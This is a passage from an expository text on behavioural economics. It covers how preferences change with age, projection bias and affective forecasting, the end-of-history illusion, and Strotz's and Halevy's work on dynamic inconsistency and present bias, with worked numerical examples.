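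Even if a person becomes less patient as she ages, she may still care as much about the future. Suppose she would rather have 130 in ten years than 100 now, provided she lives to spend it. At 30 she is almost certain to live another ten years, so she waits. At 80 her chance may be 0.4, which makes the later payment worth 52 to her on average, so she takes the 100. The chance of dying matters much less over a one-year wait, so a sharp fall in patience over short waits would be better evidence that her preferences had changed.

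Studies of sexual desire show how much comparing people of different ages can differ from following the same people over time. Aavik, Täht and colleagues (2026), in *Associations of Sexual Desire with Demographic and Relationship Variables*, analysed answers from 67,334 people in the Estonian Biobank and found that desire was lower among older people, with a steeper decline with age for women. Men's desire was highest at about 40, while women's was lower at each older age from early adulthood on (Hedrih, 2026, *Men's sexual desire peaks around age 40, large new study finds*). Aavik told Euronews (2026) that desire lasts longer than would be expected from hormones alone.

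The Estonian team measured desire with only two statements, "I have strong sexual urges" and "I do not think much about sex", and asked each person once. People who had had a child in the past year reported slightly more desire than others, perhaps because new parents tend to be young. In contrast, *Does Sexual Desire Fluctuate More Among Women than Men?* (Harris, Hornsey and colleagues, 2023) describes two studies that followed newlyweds for four years or a little more and found that women's desire declined while men's stayed fairly stable. The decline was steeper among women who gave birth. The newlywed studies are the better guide for a couple planning a family because they tracked the same people over time.

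Harris and colleagues also measured sexual desire in Finnish twins three times over 13 years and found that women's varied more than men's. In two other samples, they found no significant difference between the sexes in how much desire varied over a week. *Age Effects on Women's and Men's Dyadic and Solitary Sexual Desire*, an online survey of more than 8,000 people, found no general straight-line relation between desire and age. Women's desire for sex with a partner stayed at a similar level from their mid-twenties to their mid-forties.

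Preferences also depend partly on generation. *Cohort Differences in the Importance of Sexuality* (Kolodziejczak, Drewelies et al., 2019) compared Dutch people aged 55 to 64 in 1992–93 with people of the same age twenty years later. The later group rated sexuality as more important, by less than 0.15 standard deviations overall but by 0.56 among women without a partner. A single woman of 35 who judges by today's 60-year-olds may therefore underestimate how much sex will matter to her at that age.

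### What one person can infer from an average

A group's average can change while everyone keeps the same rank. If all the members of a pension fund become more cautious by the same amount, the boldest member at 30 is still the boldest at 70. The average can also stay the same while members change places, with some growing bolder as others grow more cautious. Psychologists call the stability of people's ranks rank-order stability, and measure it with a correlation between their scores at two dates. A correlation of 1 means that everyone has kept their place, and 0 means that the earlier ranking does not help predict the later one.

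For the Big Five, Atherton and colleagues found correlations between 0.66 and 0.80 alongside the small average declines. The average correlation for the Dutch values was much lower, at 0.44 over 12 years, but Leijen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.53 between the first two rounds, a year apart. Few people's basic values are likely to have changed that much in a year, so careless or inconsistent answers probably account for much of the gap between 0.53 and a perfect correlation. If nobody's values changed in that first year, the stability of the values themselves over 12 years would be roughly 0.83 (0.44 divided by 0.53).

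In the same study, Leijen and colleagues fitted a straight line to each person's ratings and reported the average and spread of the slopes. These figures can be used to estimate how often individuals change in the same direction as the average. Among baby-boomer women without higher education, the importance of stimulation (novelty and excitement) fell by an average of 0.014 points a year, but the slopes had a standard deviation of about 0.039. If the slopes follow a bell curve, about 64% of these women came to care less about stimulation and 36% came to care more, so the average decline predicts poorly how any one of them changed.

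Among Millennial women with the same education, the average fall was 0.046 points a year, and the same calculation gives a decline for about 88 in 100 of them. So a young woman can infer a good deal from her generation's average, while a woman in her fifties can infer rather little, at least about this value over 12 years. These figures may make people look steadier than they are, because the study included only participants who answered in every round.

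Someone's own past answers are a better guide to her values than her age is, and knowing more about her background doesn't help much. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that age, gender, birth cohort, time in the panel and the state of the economy together explained between 0.4% and 5.7% of the variation in each value.

### Spending after retirement

Older people often behave differently because their abilities have changed. Wright and colleagues found that the frequency of exercise falls by 1.46 SDs between ages 15 and 90. Health limitations rise by 1.99 SDs over the same years, so the decline probably doesn't just reflect a weaker taste for exercise. Preferences can also change while behavior stays the same. The importance of religion to people rises by 0.35 SD, but they go to church as often at 90 as at 15.

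Spending after retirement involves several such changes at once. Suppose a woman spends 40,000 in her last year of work, at 64, and will live on her savings afterwards. Her utility is the logarithm of what she spends, there is no interest, and she doesn't mean to leave any money behind. By 74 her spending could fall a long way without any change in her preferences:

- Commuting and work lunches cost her 4,000 a year. Without them she spends 36,000.
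- At 64 she has a 0.85 chance of living to 74, so she plans to spend only 0.85 times as much in that year, or 30,600.
- She expects spending to be worth a tenth less to her at 74 because of poor health (for some people illness makes money more useful), which brings the plan down to about 27,500.
- Just before she turns 74, a fall in share prices takes a tenth of her remaining savings. She cuts her spending by a tenth, to about 24,800.

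At 64 she would have agreed to every one of these cuts, though an observer might say that she has become frugal. Having fewer years left can also lead her to spend more. If she learns at 74 that she has only five years to live, the same utility function implies that she should spend her savings faster.

To find a change in fundamental preference, one has to hold circumstances such as health and finances fixed. Suppose a 64-year-old woman considers what to do with a spare 5,000 if she is 74 with bad knees and modest savings, and she prefers a cruise to a gift for her granddaughter. At 74, in that same situation, she prefers to give the money away. Her health and finances don't explain the reversal, though she may have learned since then that cruises bore her.

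Survey researchers can rarely ask such precise questions, so they compare people in similar circumstances. Willingness to take risks still falls with age in these comparisons. Dohmen and colleagues found nearly the same decline after adjusting for education and income, and again, in a separate German survey, after adjusting for how far ahead people plan. Older people in that survey also took fewer risks in a lottery with real money and stated odds, so seeing more danger in the world can't fully explain the decline. Mental decline is harder to rule out as a cause. It tends to accompany a lower willingness to take risks, and someone who avoids a lottery because the odds confuse her may want the prizes as much as ever.

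Someone who only wants to forecast what the saver will choose at 70 can ignore these distinctions. Dohmen and colleagues left income and wealth out of their main model because they wanted to measure all of ageing's effects on risk-taking, direct and indirect.

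## How well people predict their own later preferences

People choosing a pension typically imagine what they will want at 70, but they rely on their current tastes to do so. This tends to make their predictions too close to their present preferences. They usually know how their tastes will change but underestimate by how much.

### The projection-bias model

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, call this tendency projection bias and express it in a formula. Let u(c, s) be the utility of consuming c in state s, where the state is whatever shifts a person's tastes, such as hunger, mood, habit or the weather. A person now in state s predicts that the utility of c in a later state s′ will be

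(1 − α)u(c, s′) + αu(c, s)

The number α lies between 0 and 1. A person with an α of 0 predicts her later tastes correctly, and a person with an α of 1 expects them to be the same as today's.

A man is thinking of buying a garden pool that will last for 100 summer days. A day with the pool is worth 6 to him if it is hot and 1 if it is cool. One day in five is hot, so the average day is worth 2. His α is 0.4.

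| | Value on a hot day | Value on a cool day | Average day | All 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 6 | 1 | 2 | 200 |
| His prediction if he shops on a hot day | 6 | 3 | 3.6 | 360 |
| His prediction if he shops on a cool day | 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 160 |

On a hot day he will buy the pool at 250, though he shouldn't, and on a cool day he will refuse it at 180, though he should buy it. With only one chance to buy, he could make either mistake. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that repeated chances make overbuying more likely, because he can correct a mistaken refusal on the next hot day but can't easily undo a mistaken purchase. If he passes the shop on ten days and each has a one-in-five chance of being hot, the chance that at least one is hot is about 0.89.

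The bias can also upset a savings plan. The man in the earlier example judges each period's spending against half of what he spent in the period before. If he has 120 to spend over three periods, no habit at the start and an α of 0.5, his best plan is to spend 22.9, 38.1 and 59.0. But he underrates how quickly he will get used to spending more, so he plans 28.6, 39.3 and 52.1. After the first period, he is used to a higher standard and feels it more strongly than he expected. He then raises his second-period spending to 40.5, which leaves 50.9 for the third, even though his income and prices haven't changed.

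Loewenstein and colleagues prove that, in a similar three-period model with the most commonly used utility functions, a person who is building up a habit revises her spending upwards in this way. They suggest that this may be one reason households save less than they intended. People who misjudge their own present bias, the extra weight they give to whatever happens now, would also fall short of their savings plans.

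The formula is deliberately crude. It uses one α for every kind of state, which implies that a person who has never taken cocaine can predict the cravings of addiction as well as she predicts thirst. It also assumes that people don't notice their own bias, but a shopper can know that she buys too much when hungry and still misjudge each item as she puts it in the trolley.

### Snacks, coats and cars

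In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) tested the idea on 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam, including banks, shops and a hospital. They offered each person a free snack, to be delivered a week later, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. People could choose fruit or an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar or crisps. The researchers asked some people to choose after lunch, when most would be full, and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. The table shows the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack.

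| State when choosing | Snack due when hungry | Snack due when full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

Loewenstein and colleagues treat the 78% and the 26% as people's real tastes, because those two groups chose in the same state in which they would eat. People who were full allowed for being hungry the following week, since 56% of them chose an unhealthy snack for the afternoon and only 26% for after lunch. But they didn't allow for it enough, because 56% is 22 points below the 78%. Dividing those 22 points by the 52-point difference between 78% and 26% gives an α of about 0.4. The same calculation for hungry people choosing an after-lunch snack gives about 0.3. These are rough figures, because α applies to utilities and the table gives percentages of people.

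A week later, Read and van Leeuwen came back at the promised time and let everyone choose again. About 7 in 10 of those who had picked fruit now took an unhealthy snack, while only about 1 in 20 switched the other way. Read and van Leeuwen don't count all of these switches as failed predictions. Some of the people who switched had made their first choice while hungry, for an afternoon when they would be hungry again, so to predict what they would want, they only had to notice what they wanted at that moment. They seem to have wanted fruit for next week and chocolate for today, and a person can have these conflicting preferences while predicting both correctly.

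The time of day is an imperfect stand-in for hunger, because office workers at five o'clock are also tired and perhaps bored. This hardly matters for the theory, since tiredness is a state too, but it means we can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect comes from hunger.

Experiments with coffee mugs produced a similar pattern. People who own a mug usually ask more for it than others will pay. In a study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, owners asked $6.37 on average and non-owners offered $1.85. The researchers then paid people for guessing the other side's price correctly. Owners guessed that buyers would offer $3.93, and non-owners guessed that sellers would ask $4.39, so both groups expected a gap but underestimated its size by nearly half. These people were predicting others' behavior, which isn't quite the same as predicting their own. But in another experiment, people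 imagined owning a mug and named a selling price, then asked for more once they had received one.

People have more reason to think hard about buying a winter coat than about choosing a free snack or a mug, and they can return the coat if they regret buying it. *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) uses records of catalogue orders for cold-weather items. It estimates that customers are 3.95 percent more likely to return an item if the temperature is 30°F lower on the day they order it. This increase is relative to the usual return rate, so if 20 in 100 orders normally came back, slightly less than one more would be returned.

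Coat returns are better evidence of misprediction than coat sales. More people might order coats on a cold day simply because the cold reminds them that they need one, and they should then be happy to keep it. People who overestimate how often they will want the coat are more likely to change their minds when it arrives. The effect is small, so most people who order a coat on a freezing day apparently do want one.

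In *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015) analyzed more than 40 million vehicle transactions. Buyers were more likely to choose a convertible when the weather was warm and sunny, and four-wheel drive after snow. A car lasts for years, so the weather on the day of purchase should make almost no difference. Busse and colleagues concluded that none of the ordinary explanations they considered could account for the whole effect, though some buyers may have waited for a sunny day to test-drive a convertible they already wanted.

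Projection bias is one possible psychological cause, and attention is another. Sunshine may draw a buyer's attention to the folding roof and so give it more weight in his decision, even if he knows exactly how much he will enjoy it in November. A later study of household appliances, *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables*, favours the attention explanation. Shops sold more air conditioners on hot days and fewer dryers on hot, windy ones, and the weather had no effect on sales of appliances whose usefulness doesn't depend on it. These results fit projection bias well, but shoppers looking for an air conditioner also searched less intensively in the heat, and the models they looked at and bought were less energy-efficient. Someone who overestimates how often he will run an air conditioner should care more about its running costs, so projection bias alone would seem to push him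 towards an efficient model. Attention could explain the less efficient choices, because a hot shopper thinking only about getting cool might well ignore the energy label.

In some studies, people expected their tastes to change more than they actually did, which doesn't fit projection bias. Read and van Leeuwen cite work by Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell in which people greatly overestimated how quickly they would tire of the same food or music. In another study, people choosing snacks in advance asked for more variety than they wanted when the time came. Noise is a different kind of exception, because people seem to expect to get used to it but tend to become more irritated. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge the case of noise but write that virtually all the evidence they know of is consistent with projection bias. That claim looks too strong given the work on food and music.

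In all these exceptions, people may already have had a rule about how their taste would change. People who apply familiar rules such as "you get bored of the same thing" or "you get used to noise" can predict too much change or change in the wrong direction. With hunger and ownership, people instead have to imagine the later state, and their present state makes that harder.

### Predicting one's feelings

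People also mispredict how happy or unhappy a change in their lives will make them. In one study that Loewenstein and colleagues report, healthy people predicted that life on kidney dialysis would rate 0.39 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health). Dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. Because this compares different people, researchers also asked patients on a transplant waiting list how good their lives would be a year later with and without a new kidney. Patients who got a kidney went on to report a worse life than they had predicted, and those who didn't reported a better one than they had predicted.

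People can mispredict their feelings and still predict their preferences correctly. Healthy people and dialysis patients agree that a working kidney is better than dialysis, but they may disagree about how much risk to take to get one. Suppose that the healthy person's rating of dialysis, 0.39, and the patient's, 0.56, are utilities on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for perfect health. If a surgeon offers an operation with an even chance of perfect health or death, its expected utility is 0.5, so the healthy person would accept it and the patient would refuse. Someone who signed instructions for her own care before she fell ill could therefore commit herself to an operation that she would later turn down.

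The usual explanation for the gap is that people underestimate how much they will get used to illness, or to a new job or climate. Assistant professors, for example, expected getting or missing tenure to affect their happiness more than former assistant professors said it had.

Loewenstein and colleagues note that the gap between patients' and healthy people's ratings grew when researchers made the scale more precise. This is their answer to the objection that patients use the scale differently, and call a life 0.8 because they compare it with the lives of other patients. A wide range of prompts to think about the rest of a patient's life, such as friends and television, lowered healthy people's estimates. This is evidence against the suggestion that their estimates are low because they think only about the dialysis machine. Prompting them to think about how they would adapt brought their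 estimates closer to the patients' own ratings, which fairly directly supports the usual explanation.

In 2012, the psychologist Linda Levine and her colleagues argued that much of the reported error in people's predictions of their feelings comes from a mismatch between the questions asked before and after an event. If a researcher asks how happy you will be if your candidate wins, you are likely to answer about the win, but if the researcher asks after the election how happy you are in general, you answer about your whole day. Your predicted and actual feelings will then differ even if you forecast perfectly. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who had done much of the original research, replied that people also overestimate their reactions in studies that ask the same question both times. The error is probably real but smaller than the early studies implied.

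Adaptation has limits too. A 2007 study by Richard Lucas used British and German panel data to follow people before and after they became disabled. Their life satisfaction dropped and mostly didn't recover. A healthy person who expects disability to make her less happy for a long time may be right, even if she is wrong about how bad each day will be.

Many choices depend more on which option a person will like best than on how much she will like it. Someone deciding between two jobs can rank them correctly even if she exaggerates how much she will like both. The evidence is only mildly encouraging. Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling pooled earlier studies in 2012 and found an average correlation of about 0.28 between the feelings people predicted and the feelings they later reported. So people who expect to be happier than others do tend to be happier, but with many exceptions.

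### The end-of-history illusion

The pension saver has to look forty years ahead, much further than anyone choosing a snack. The best-known study of long-range forecasts is *The End of History Illusion*, which the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published in 2013. It covered more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, who described their present personality, values or preferences. Some then answered again as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later.

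Quoidbach and colleagues compared how much people expected to change over the next ten years with how much people ten years older said they had changed over the past ten. For example, they compared 30-year-olds' predictions of how they would change by 40 with 40-year-olds' reports of how they had changed since 30. The younger group predicted less change than the older group remembered. This was true across adulthood, although older people reported less change than young people did. People seem to think they have more or less finished changing.

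People surveyed by the same team said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier perform the following week.

The 40-year-olds may remember more change than there was. Read and van Leeuwen cite research showing that people reconstruct their old opinions from their present ones and a theory of how people change. Those who believe that everyone grows more conservative with age, for example, tend to remember themselves as more liberal than they were. The same research also gives a reason to expect the opposite error, because people who rely on their present opinions to recall past ones will remember too little change. Nobody can tell from the memories alone which error is larger.

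Quoidbach and colleagues checked the memories against an American panel that had measured people's personalities twice, about ten years apart. The measured changes were about as large as the remembered ones and larger than the predicted ones. This supports the accuracy of the memories but doesn't prove it, because the measure counted both rises and falls as change, so a careless answer in either round looks like change. The Dutch panel on values seems to contain many such answers. People are probably more consistent when they describe their present and future selves in one sitting than when they answer years apart.

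Ignoring the direction of change would cause another problem even if everyone's memory were perfect. Suppose a woman rates the importance of security at 3 today and knows that in ten years she is equally likely to rate it 2, 3 or 4. Her best single guess is 3, so she appears to predict no change, although she knows how much she might change and just can't tell in which direction. Ten years later, people like her will report an average change, up or down, of two thirds of a point. The price of the concert ticket is better evidence here, because a person who knew her taste might change, even without knowing how, would still offer less for the ticket. But the bands may also differ in other ways. For example, a group that was popular ten years ago may have lost its singer.

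The most convincing test is to record people's forecasts, wait, and ask the same people again. Hannes Schwandt's *Unmet Aspirations as an Explanation for the Age U-shape in Wellbeing* (2016) did this for life satisfaction, using a German panel that asked people how satisfied they were and how satisfied they expected to be in five years. Young adults overestimated their future satisfaction, and older people underestimated theirs. The young adults expected an improvement that mostly didn't happen, which is close to the reverse of the end-of-history illusion. But satisfaction isn't a preference, and people may well expect their lives to improve while expecting to want the same things.

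Studies that test how accurately people remember changes in themselves have also had mixed results. Richard Robins and colleagues measured students' personalities at the start and end of four years at university, then asked the students how they had changed. Their reports agreed only moderately with the changes in their scores. Remembered change is therefore an unreliable way to judge one person's forecast, even if the errors partly cancel out in a large group.

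The illusion probably exists, but the 2013 comparison likely overstates its size. The saver has good reason to think she will change more than she feels she will, but she can't learn from these studies how much more.

### What an unbiased forecaster would still get wrong

Forecasts would still be inaccurate without the bias, because people change by different amounts. Suppose a group's willingness to take risks falls by an average of 0.9 standard deviations between the ages of 30 and 70, roughly the fall that the saver would face if ageing caused the whole Dutch decline. Individual changes vary around that average with a spread of 0.8 (an invented figure). If everyone predicts no change, their typical error is 1.2. If they foresee half of the average change, as people with an α of 0.5 would, it is about 0.92. If they predict the average correctly, it is still 0.8.

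Chance events account for some of that remaining error. Dietrich and List's businessman, who survived a plane crash and then devoted his life to charity, could have known beforehand that crashes happen and that survivors sometimes change, but not that he would be one of them. Less dramatic chance events, such as who sits at the next desk in a first job, probably matter more often.

Some things that will shape a person's preferences don't exist yet when she makes the forecast. Someone who turned 30 in 1980 could not have predicted how much she would enjoy video calls with her grandchildren, because she had never seen one. She might have guessed correctly that she would value her family more, but that broad forecast would not have given her a reason to set aside money for a computer.

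Small differences between people can also grow. Two flatmates may score the same at 30 on any questionnaire about how much they like music. One of them moves to a street near a concert hall and starts going every week. If listening strengthens a taste for music, as Marshall thought, by 70 she may plan her holidays around festivals while her old flatmate never turns on the radio. An economist might predict their average interest in music quite well without predicting either person's correctly.

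Training can reduce projection bias, at least for a while, as when researchers prompted healthy people to think about adapting to illness. But working around the bias is often easier than removing it. A man who wants to buy a pool on a hot day can look at the price again on a cool day, and be more confident if he still wants it. A shopper can eat before going to the supermarket instead of learning to predict her appetite better.

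Data on other people mostly help correct errors about the average. From panel studies, the saver could learn that she will probably grow more cautious than she expects, but not how far she will differ from the average. Her own records can help correct errors of memory. Read and van Leeuwen mention a person who remembers having been a liberal until finding an old "vote Nixon" badge in a drawer. A diary of what she wanted at 20, and what she expected to want at 30, would show her how far off her past forecasts were.

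Testimony from people who have been in a particular state is most useful when that state is hard to imagine. In 2009 Gilbert and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a speed date with a particular man. The women predicted better when they knew how much one other woman had enjoyed meeting him than when they had seen his photograph and profile. A dialysis patient's report can similarly help a healthy person predict how they would feel on dialysis. Such reports help less when the two people are less alike. Experiences that change what a person cares about, which the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative, raise further difficulties.

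These methods help little with events that are hard to foresee, such as a crash, an invention or a new neighbour. If 7 in 10 savers come to prefer the income by age 70, a careful 30-year-old who knows herself well might raise her estimate of her own chance of doing so from 0.7 to 0.8, or lower it to 0.6. She would need unusually good evidence to go much further.

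## Why a plan made today may be abandoned later

A person can abandon a plan even when every forecast behind it was right, as some of the Amsterdam workers who switched from fruit to chocolate seem to have done. This is called dynamic inconsistency. The plan that is best by the person's preferences today won't be best by their preferences when it is time to carry it out.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out when a person will abandon an earlier plan. He imagined a man with a fixed stock of goods to consume between now and some final date. The man faces no risk and correctly predicts his future wants and means. Strotz asked whether the man would still follow his original plan if he were free to reconsider it.

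### Strotz's model

On date τ, the man judges a plan by the total

Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) u[C(t), t] dt, taken from date 0 to date T

Here C(t) is his consumption at date t, u is the utility he gets from it at that date, and λ(t − τ) is a weight that depends only on how far date t is from the present. Strotz sets λ(0) at 1, so the present has full weight. The integral adds up utility over very short periods, as Samuelson's sum does over years. However, λ can take any shape, not just a power of δ.

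u also depends on the date t, because some dates matter for their own sake. Strotz's example is a glass of champagne on 26 September, his birthday. If he values the glass more because it is his birthday, he gives it the same weight in June as on 25 September. If he values it less in June only because September is a long way off, its weight will grow as the date approaches.

Imagine he has one bottle, worth 10 to him on his birthday and 6 on any other day. If only the date matters, he will always want to save it for his birthday, just as the father with twins kept to his plan for the university fees. But suppose he also halves the value of anything that isn't happening today. In June, opening the bottle on the 25th is worth 3 to him and opening it on the 26th, his birthday, is worth 5, so he plans to wait. On the 25th, opening it is worth 6 and waiting is still worth 5, so he opens it.

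### Why only exponential discounting keeps every plan

Strotz proved that, in this setting, a person will later confirm every plan only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k. His proof uses rates of change in continuous time, but the same argument works with pairs of dates. Let m(t) be the extra utility from consuming a little more at date t.

1. Under the best plan at date 0, as in the father's budget, a little more consumption adds the same weighted utility at every date. So λ(t)m(t) = λ(s)m(s) for any two dates t and s.
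2. At a later date τ, with t and s still to come, he works out the best plan again. By the same reasoning, it must satisfy λ(t − τ)m(t) = λ(s − τ)m(s).
3. If he keeps the old plan, m(t) and m(s) are the same in both equations. Dividing one equation by the other gives λ(s)/λ(t) = λ(s − τ)/λ(t − τ). In Strotz's example, 1957 and 1958 must have the same relative importance in 1957 as they had in 1956.
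4. Now let t be the moment at which he reconsiders, so that t = τ. Since λ(0) = 1, the last equation becomes λ(s) = λ(τ) × λ(s − τ).
5. The weight at a distance of two years is therefore λ(1) × λ(1), the weight at three years is λ(1) × λ(1) × λ(1), and so on. Writing k for λ(1) gives λ(t) = kᵗ.

The converse also holds. If λ(t) = k^t, then moving from date 0 to date τ divides the weight of every remaining date by the same number, k^τ, so the ranking of plans stays the same. Economists call this weighting exponential discounting.

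Strotz also allows u to include several goods, memories and habits, and the result still holds as long as the present date appears only in λ. So someone who judges their spending against last year's will keep to their plan if they discount exponentially and correctly foresee how their habits will grow.

### Present bias

Strotz thought that most people are born with a discount function that gives extra weight to the near future. He pointed to people who resolve to start saving next month or to give up smoking after the weekend. He also cited car dealers who offered used cars with no down payment and nothing due for two months, and the United States Army, which gave volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted. He argued that the furlough wasn't meant to let volunteers settle their affairs, since they could have done that before enlisting.

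Economists now usually represent this present bias with the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Shefrin traces these weights to a 1968 article by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak. The factor δ discounts each further period of delay, as in Samuelson's model. The factor β, which is below 1 for a present-biased person, reduces the weight of every future period. If β is 1, the weights are exponential.

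A man has 90 to spend over three periods. His utility in each period is the logarithm of his spending, β is 0.5 and δ is 1, so he weights the periods 1, 0.5 and 0.5. With logarithmic utility, the best plan divides the money in proportion to the weights. When the second period arrives, he has 45 left and weights the last two periods 1 and 0.5.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
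| Plan he makes in period 1 | 45 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Plan he makes in period 2 | already spent | 30 | 15 |
| What he actually spends | 45 | 30 | 15 |

In period 1 he thought periods 2 and 3 equally important, but in period 2 he thinks period 2 is twice as important as period 3, so he changes his plan. By his original weights, this change is as bad as starting with about 2.6 less than the 90 he had. If he foresees this, Strotz suggests, he can bind himself in advance or choose the best plan that he will actually follow.

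Present bias is different from impatience. A woman with β = 1 and δ = 0.5 weights the three periods 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so she plans to spend about 51.4, 25.7 and 12.9. In the second period she divides the remaining 38.6 in the ratio 2 to 1, which gives 25.7 and 12.9 again, so she keeps to her plan. She still has less left for the last period than the man who abandoned his plan. Strotz accepted this, so he didn't define a spendthrift as someone who discounts the future heavily.

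Psychologists often use a hyperbolic discount function instead, in which the weight is roughly inversely proportional to the delay. For example, the weight might be 1/(1 + d), where d is the delay in days. A reward of 10 due in nine days is then worth 1 today, and a reward of 15 due in eleven days is worth 1.25, so a person with this function prefers to wait for the 15. Nine days later, the smaller reward is worth 10 and the larger one only 5, so they take the smaller one. Hyperbolic weights fall quickly at first and then more and more slowly, whereas with β and δ all the extra discounting comes in the step from now to the next period. Economists mostly use β and δ because the mathematics is easier.

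How long "now" lasts matters a lot in practice. David Laibson, the economist who did most to popularize these weights, has in mind very short periods, such as the time people spend in traffic or a checkout queue. In an experiment Ned Augenblick reported in 2018, a delay of a few hours substantially reduced present bias, which fits this view. The three periods in the table therefore shouldn't be read as decades. A present-biased saver is more likely to spend a little too much this week, intend to make up for it next week, and then do the same again.

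### Inconsistency from other sources

Present bias can't explain why the pension saver comes to prefer the income. At 70, the lump sum pays immediately, so present bias would make her like it more.

Shefrin distinguishes three kinds of change in utility functions that can produce inconsistency: changes in how people trade off the present against the future, one good against another, and one risk against another.

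Changing tastes between goods could explain the saver's reversal. Suppose she doesn't discount the future, and at age 30 she sets aside 100 to divide between sailing and heating in the year she turns 70. At 30 she weights that year's sailing at 0.6 and heating at 0.4, so with logarithmic utility she plans to spend 60 on sailing and 40 on heating. She correctly foresees that at 70 her weights for the same year will be 0.3 and 0.7, and that she will spend 30 and 70 instead. Strotz's theorem doesn't apply to her, because it requires u to stay the same as the present date moves forward, and hers changes.

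People's attitudes to risk can also make them break plans. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979 that many people prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. This pattern violates the independence axiom, and no utility function gives both preferences under the expected utility rule. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, preferring the certain 3,000 means that u(3,000) is more than 0.8 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000), so the person should also prefer the 25% chance of 3,000.

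Suppose a woman with these preferences enters a lottery with two stages. On Monday she has a 75% chance of being eliminated with nothing. If she survives, on Tuesday she can take either 3,000 or a ticket with an 80% chance of 4,000. On Sunday, her overall chance of winning is 20% for the 4,000 if she plans to take the ticket and 25% for the 3,000 if she plans to take the money, so she plans to take the ticket. But if she is still in on Tuesday, she takes the money. Surviving Monday does not justify the switch, because her plan was for what to do if she survived.

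She switches only because she considers the overall odds on Sunday but on Tuesday ignores the risk she has already escaped. Not everyone considers the overall odds when planning. When Kahneman and Tversky described a two-stage lottery of this kind and asked people to choose in advance, most chose the certain 3,000, apparently because they disregarded the first stage. Those people would have no reason to switch after getting through it.

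Even an agent whose preferences never change can be dynamically inconsistent if other people respond to its plans. In a 1977 article on government policy, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a government that doesn't want houses on a flood plain. Its best plan is to refuse to build flood defences there, since nobody who believes the refusal will build a house. But the refusal is useful only for discouraging building, so if people build anyway, the government will do better, by the same preferences, to protect them. People who realise this will build.

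### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Most experiments on present bias ask people on a single day to choose between payments at different dates. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, shows that this is not enough to tell whether they will change their minds. Say a student must choose between $100 and a larger payment a week later, and the experimenter asks how large the later payment must be for the student to wait. The experimenter can ask this in three ways:

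- A: today, about $100 now or more in a week.
- B: today, about $100 in week 4 or more in week 5.
- C: in week 4, about $100 now or more in a week.

If the student answers A and B the same way, their preferences are stationary, meaning that adding the same delay to both payments doesn't change their choice. If they answer A and C the same way, their preferences are time-invariant, meaning that they feel the same about a given delay whenever they are asked. If they answer B and C the same way, their preferences are time-consistent, meaning that they rank payments on fixed dates the same way in advance as when the time comes.

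Any two of these properties imply the third. For example, if A equals B and A equals C, then B must equal C. A student who wants $104 in A but only $102 in B will change their mind in week 4 if their preferences are time-invariant, because their answer to C will also be $104. If their preferences aren't time-invariant, their answer to C might be $102, and they would then keep to their plan.

Strotz assumed time invariance when he gave the man the same function λ on every date, shifted to start from that date. Under this assumption, the man could be consistent only by discounting exponentially, which is stationary. The father's weights of 1, 2 and 3 are neither stationary nor time-invariant, but he is still consistent.

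Halevy put these questions to first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia during compulsory weekly classes, which made later payments easy to collect and easier to trust. The students chose between $100 and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, and made similar choices for $10. The experimenters paid a few randomly chosen students according to their $100 choices and the others according to their $10 choices. After four weeks, the students chose again without seeing their earlier answers. In a second experiment, the gap was five weeks and students didn't know in advance that they would choose again. The table counts how many students gave each pattern of answers about the $100.

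| Pattern of answers | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 41 | 22 |
| Time-consistent only (B = C) | 15 | 3 |
| Stationary only (A = B) | 25 | 12 |
| Time-invariant only (A = C) | 12 | 6 |
| All three different | 24 | 16 |
| Total | 117 | 59 |

The time-consistent students made up 48% of the first group and 42% of the second. Ignoring differences of $1, which may reflect only the steps in the list of payments, raises these figures to 60% and 56%. Of the 61 inconsistent students in the first experiment, 25 had stationary preferences, so a single session would not have revealed their inconsistency. The standard account of present bias, in which someone is time-invariant but demands more money to wait when the earlier payment is immediate, fitted only 3 students in the first experiment and 5 in the second.

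Halevy suggests two reasons why students' answers might vary. One is doubt about being paid. A student who doesn't quite trust the experimenter may want a lot in return for giving up cash today, but agree to wait an extra week once the experimenter has turned up with the money in week 4. That student's preferences are consistent but not stationary. The other is a shortage of cash. A student with rent due might well refuse any later payment. Of the 37 students in the first experiment who were less patient in week 4 than they had planned to be, 18 had turned down every later payment on one of the lists, even $110 for waiting a week.

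The same explanation weakens one of Strotz's claims. He thought that poorer Americans had never learned to plan consistently, and so ate too much after pay-day and overheated their homes when they could afford coal. But people who were cold and hungry the day before have good reason to buy more food and coal on pay-day, no matter how they discount the future.

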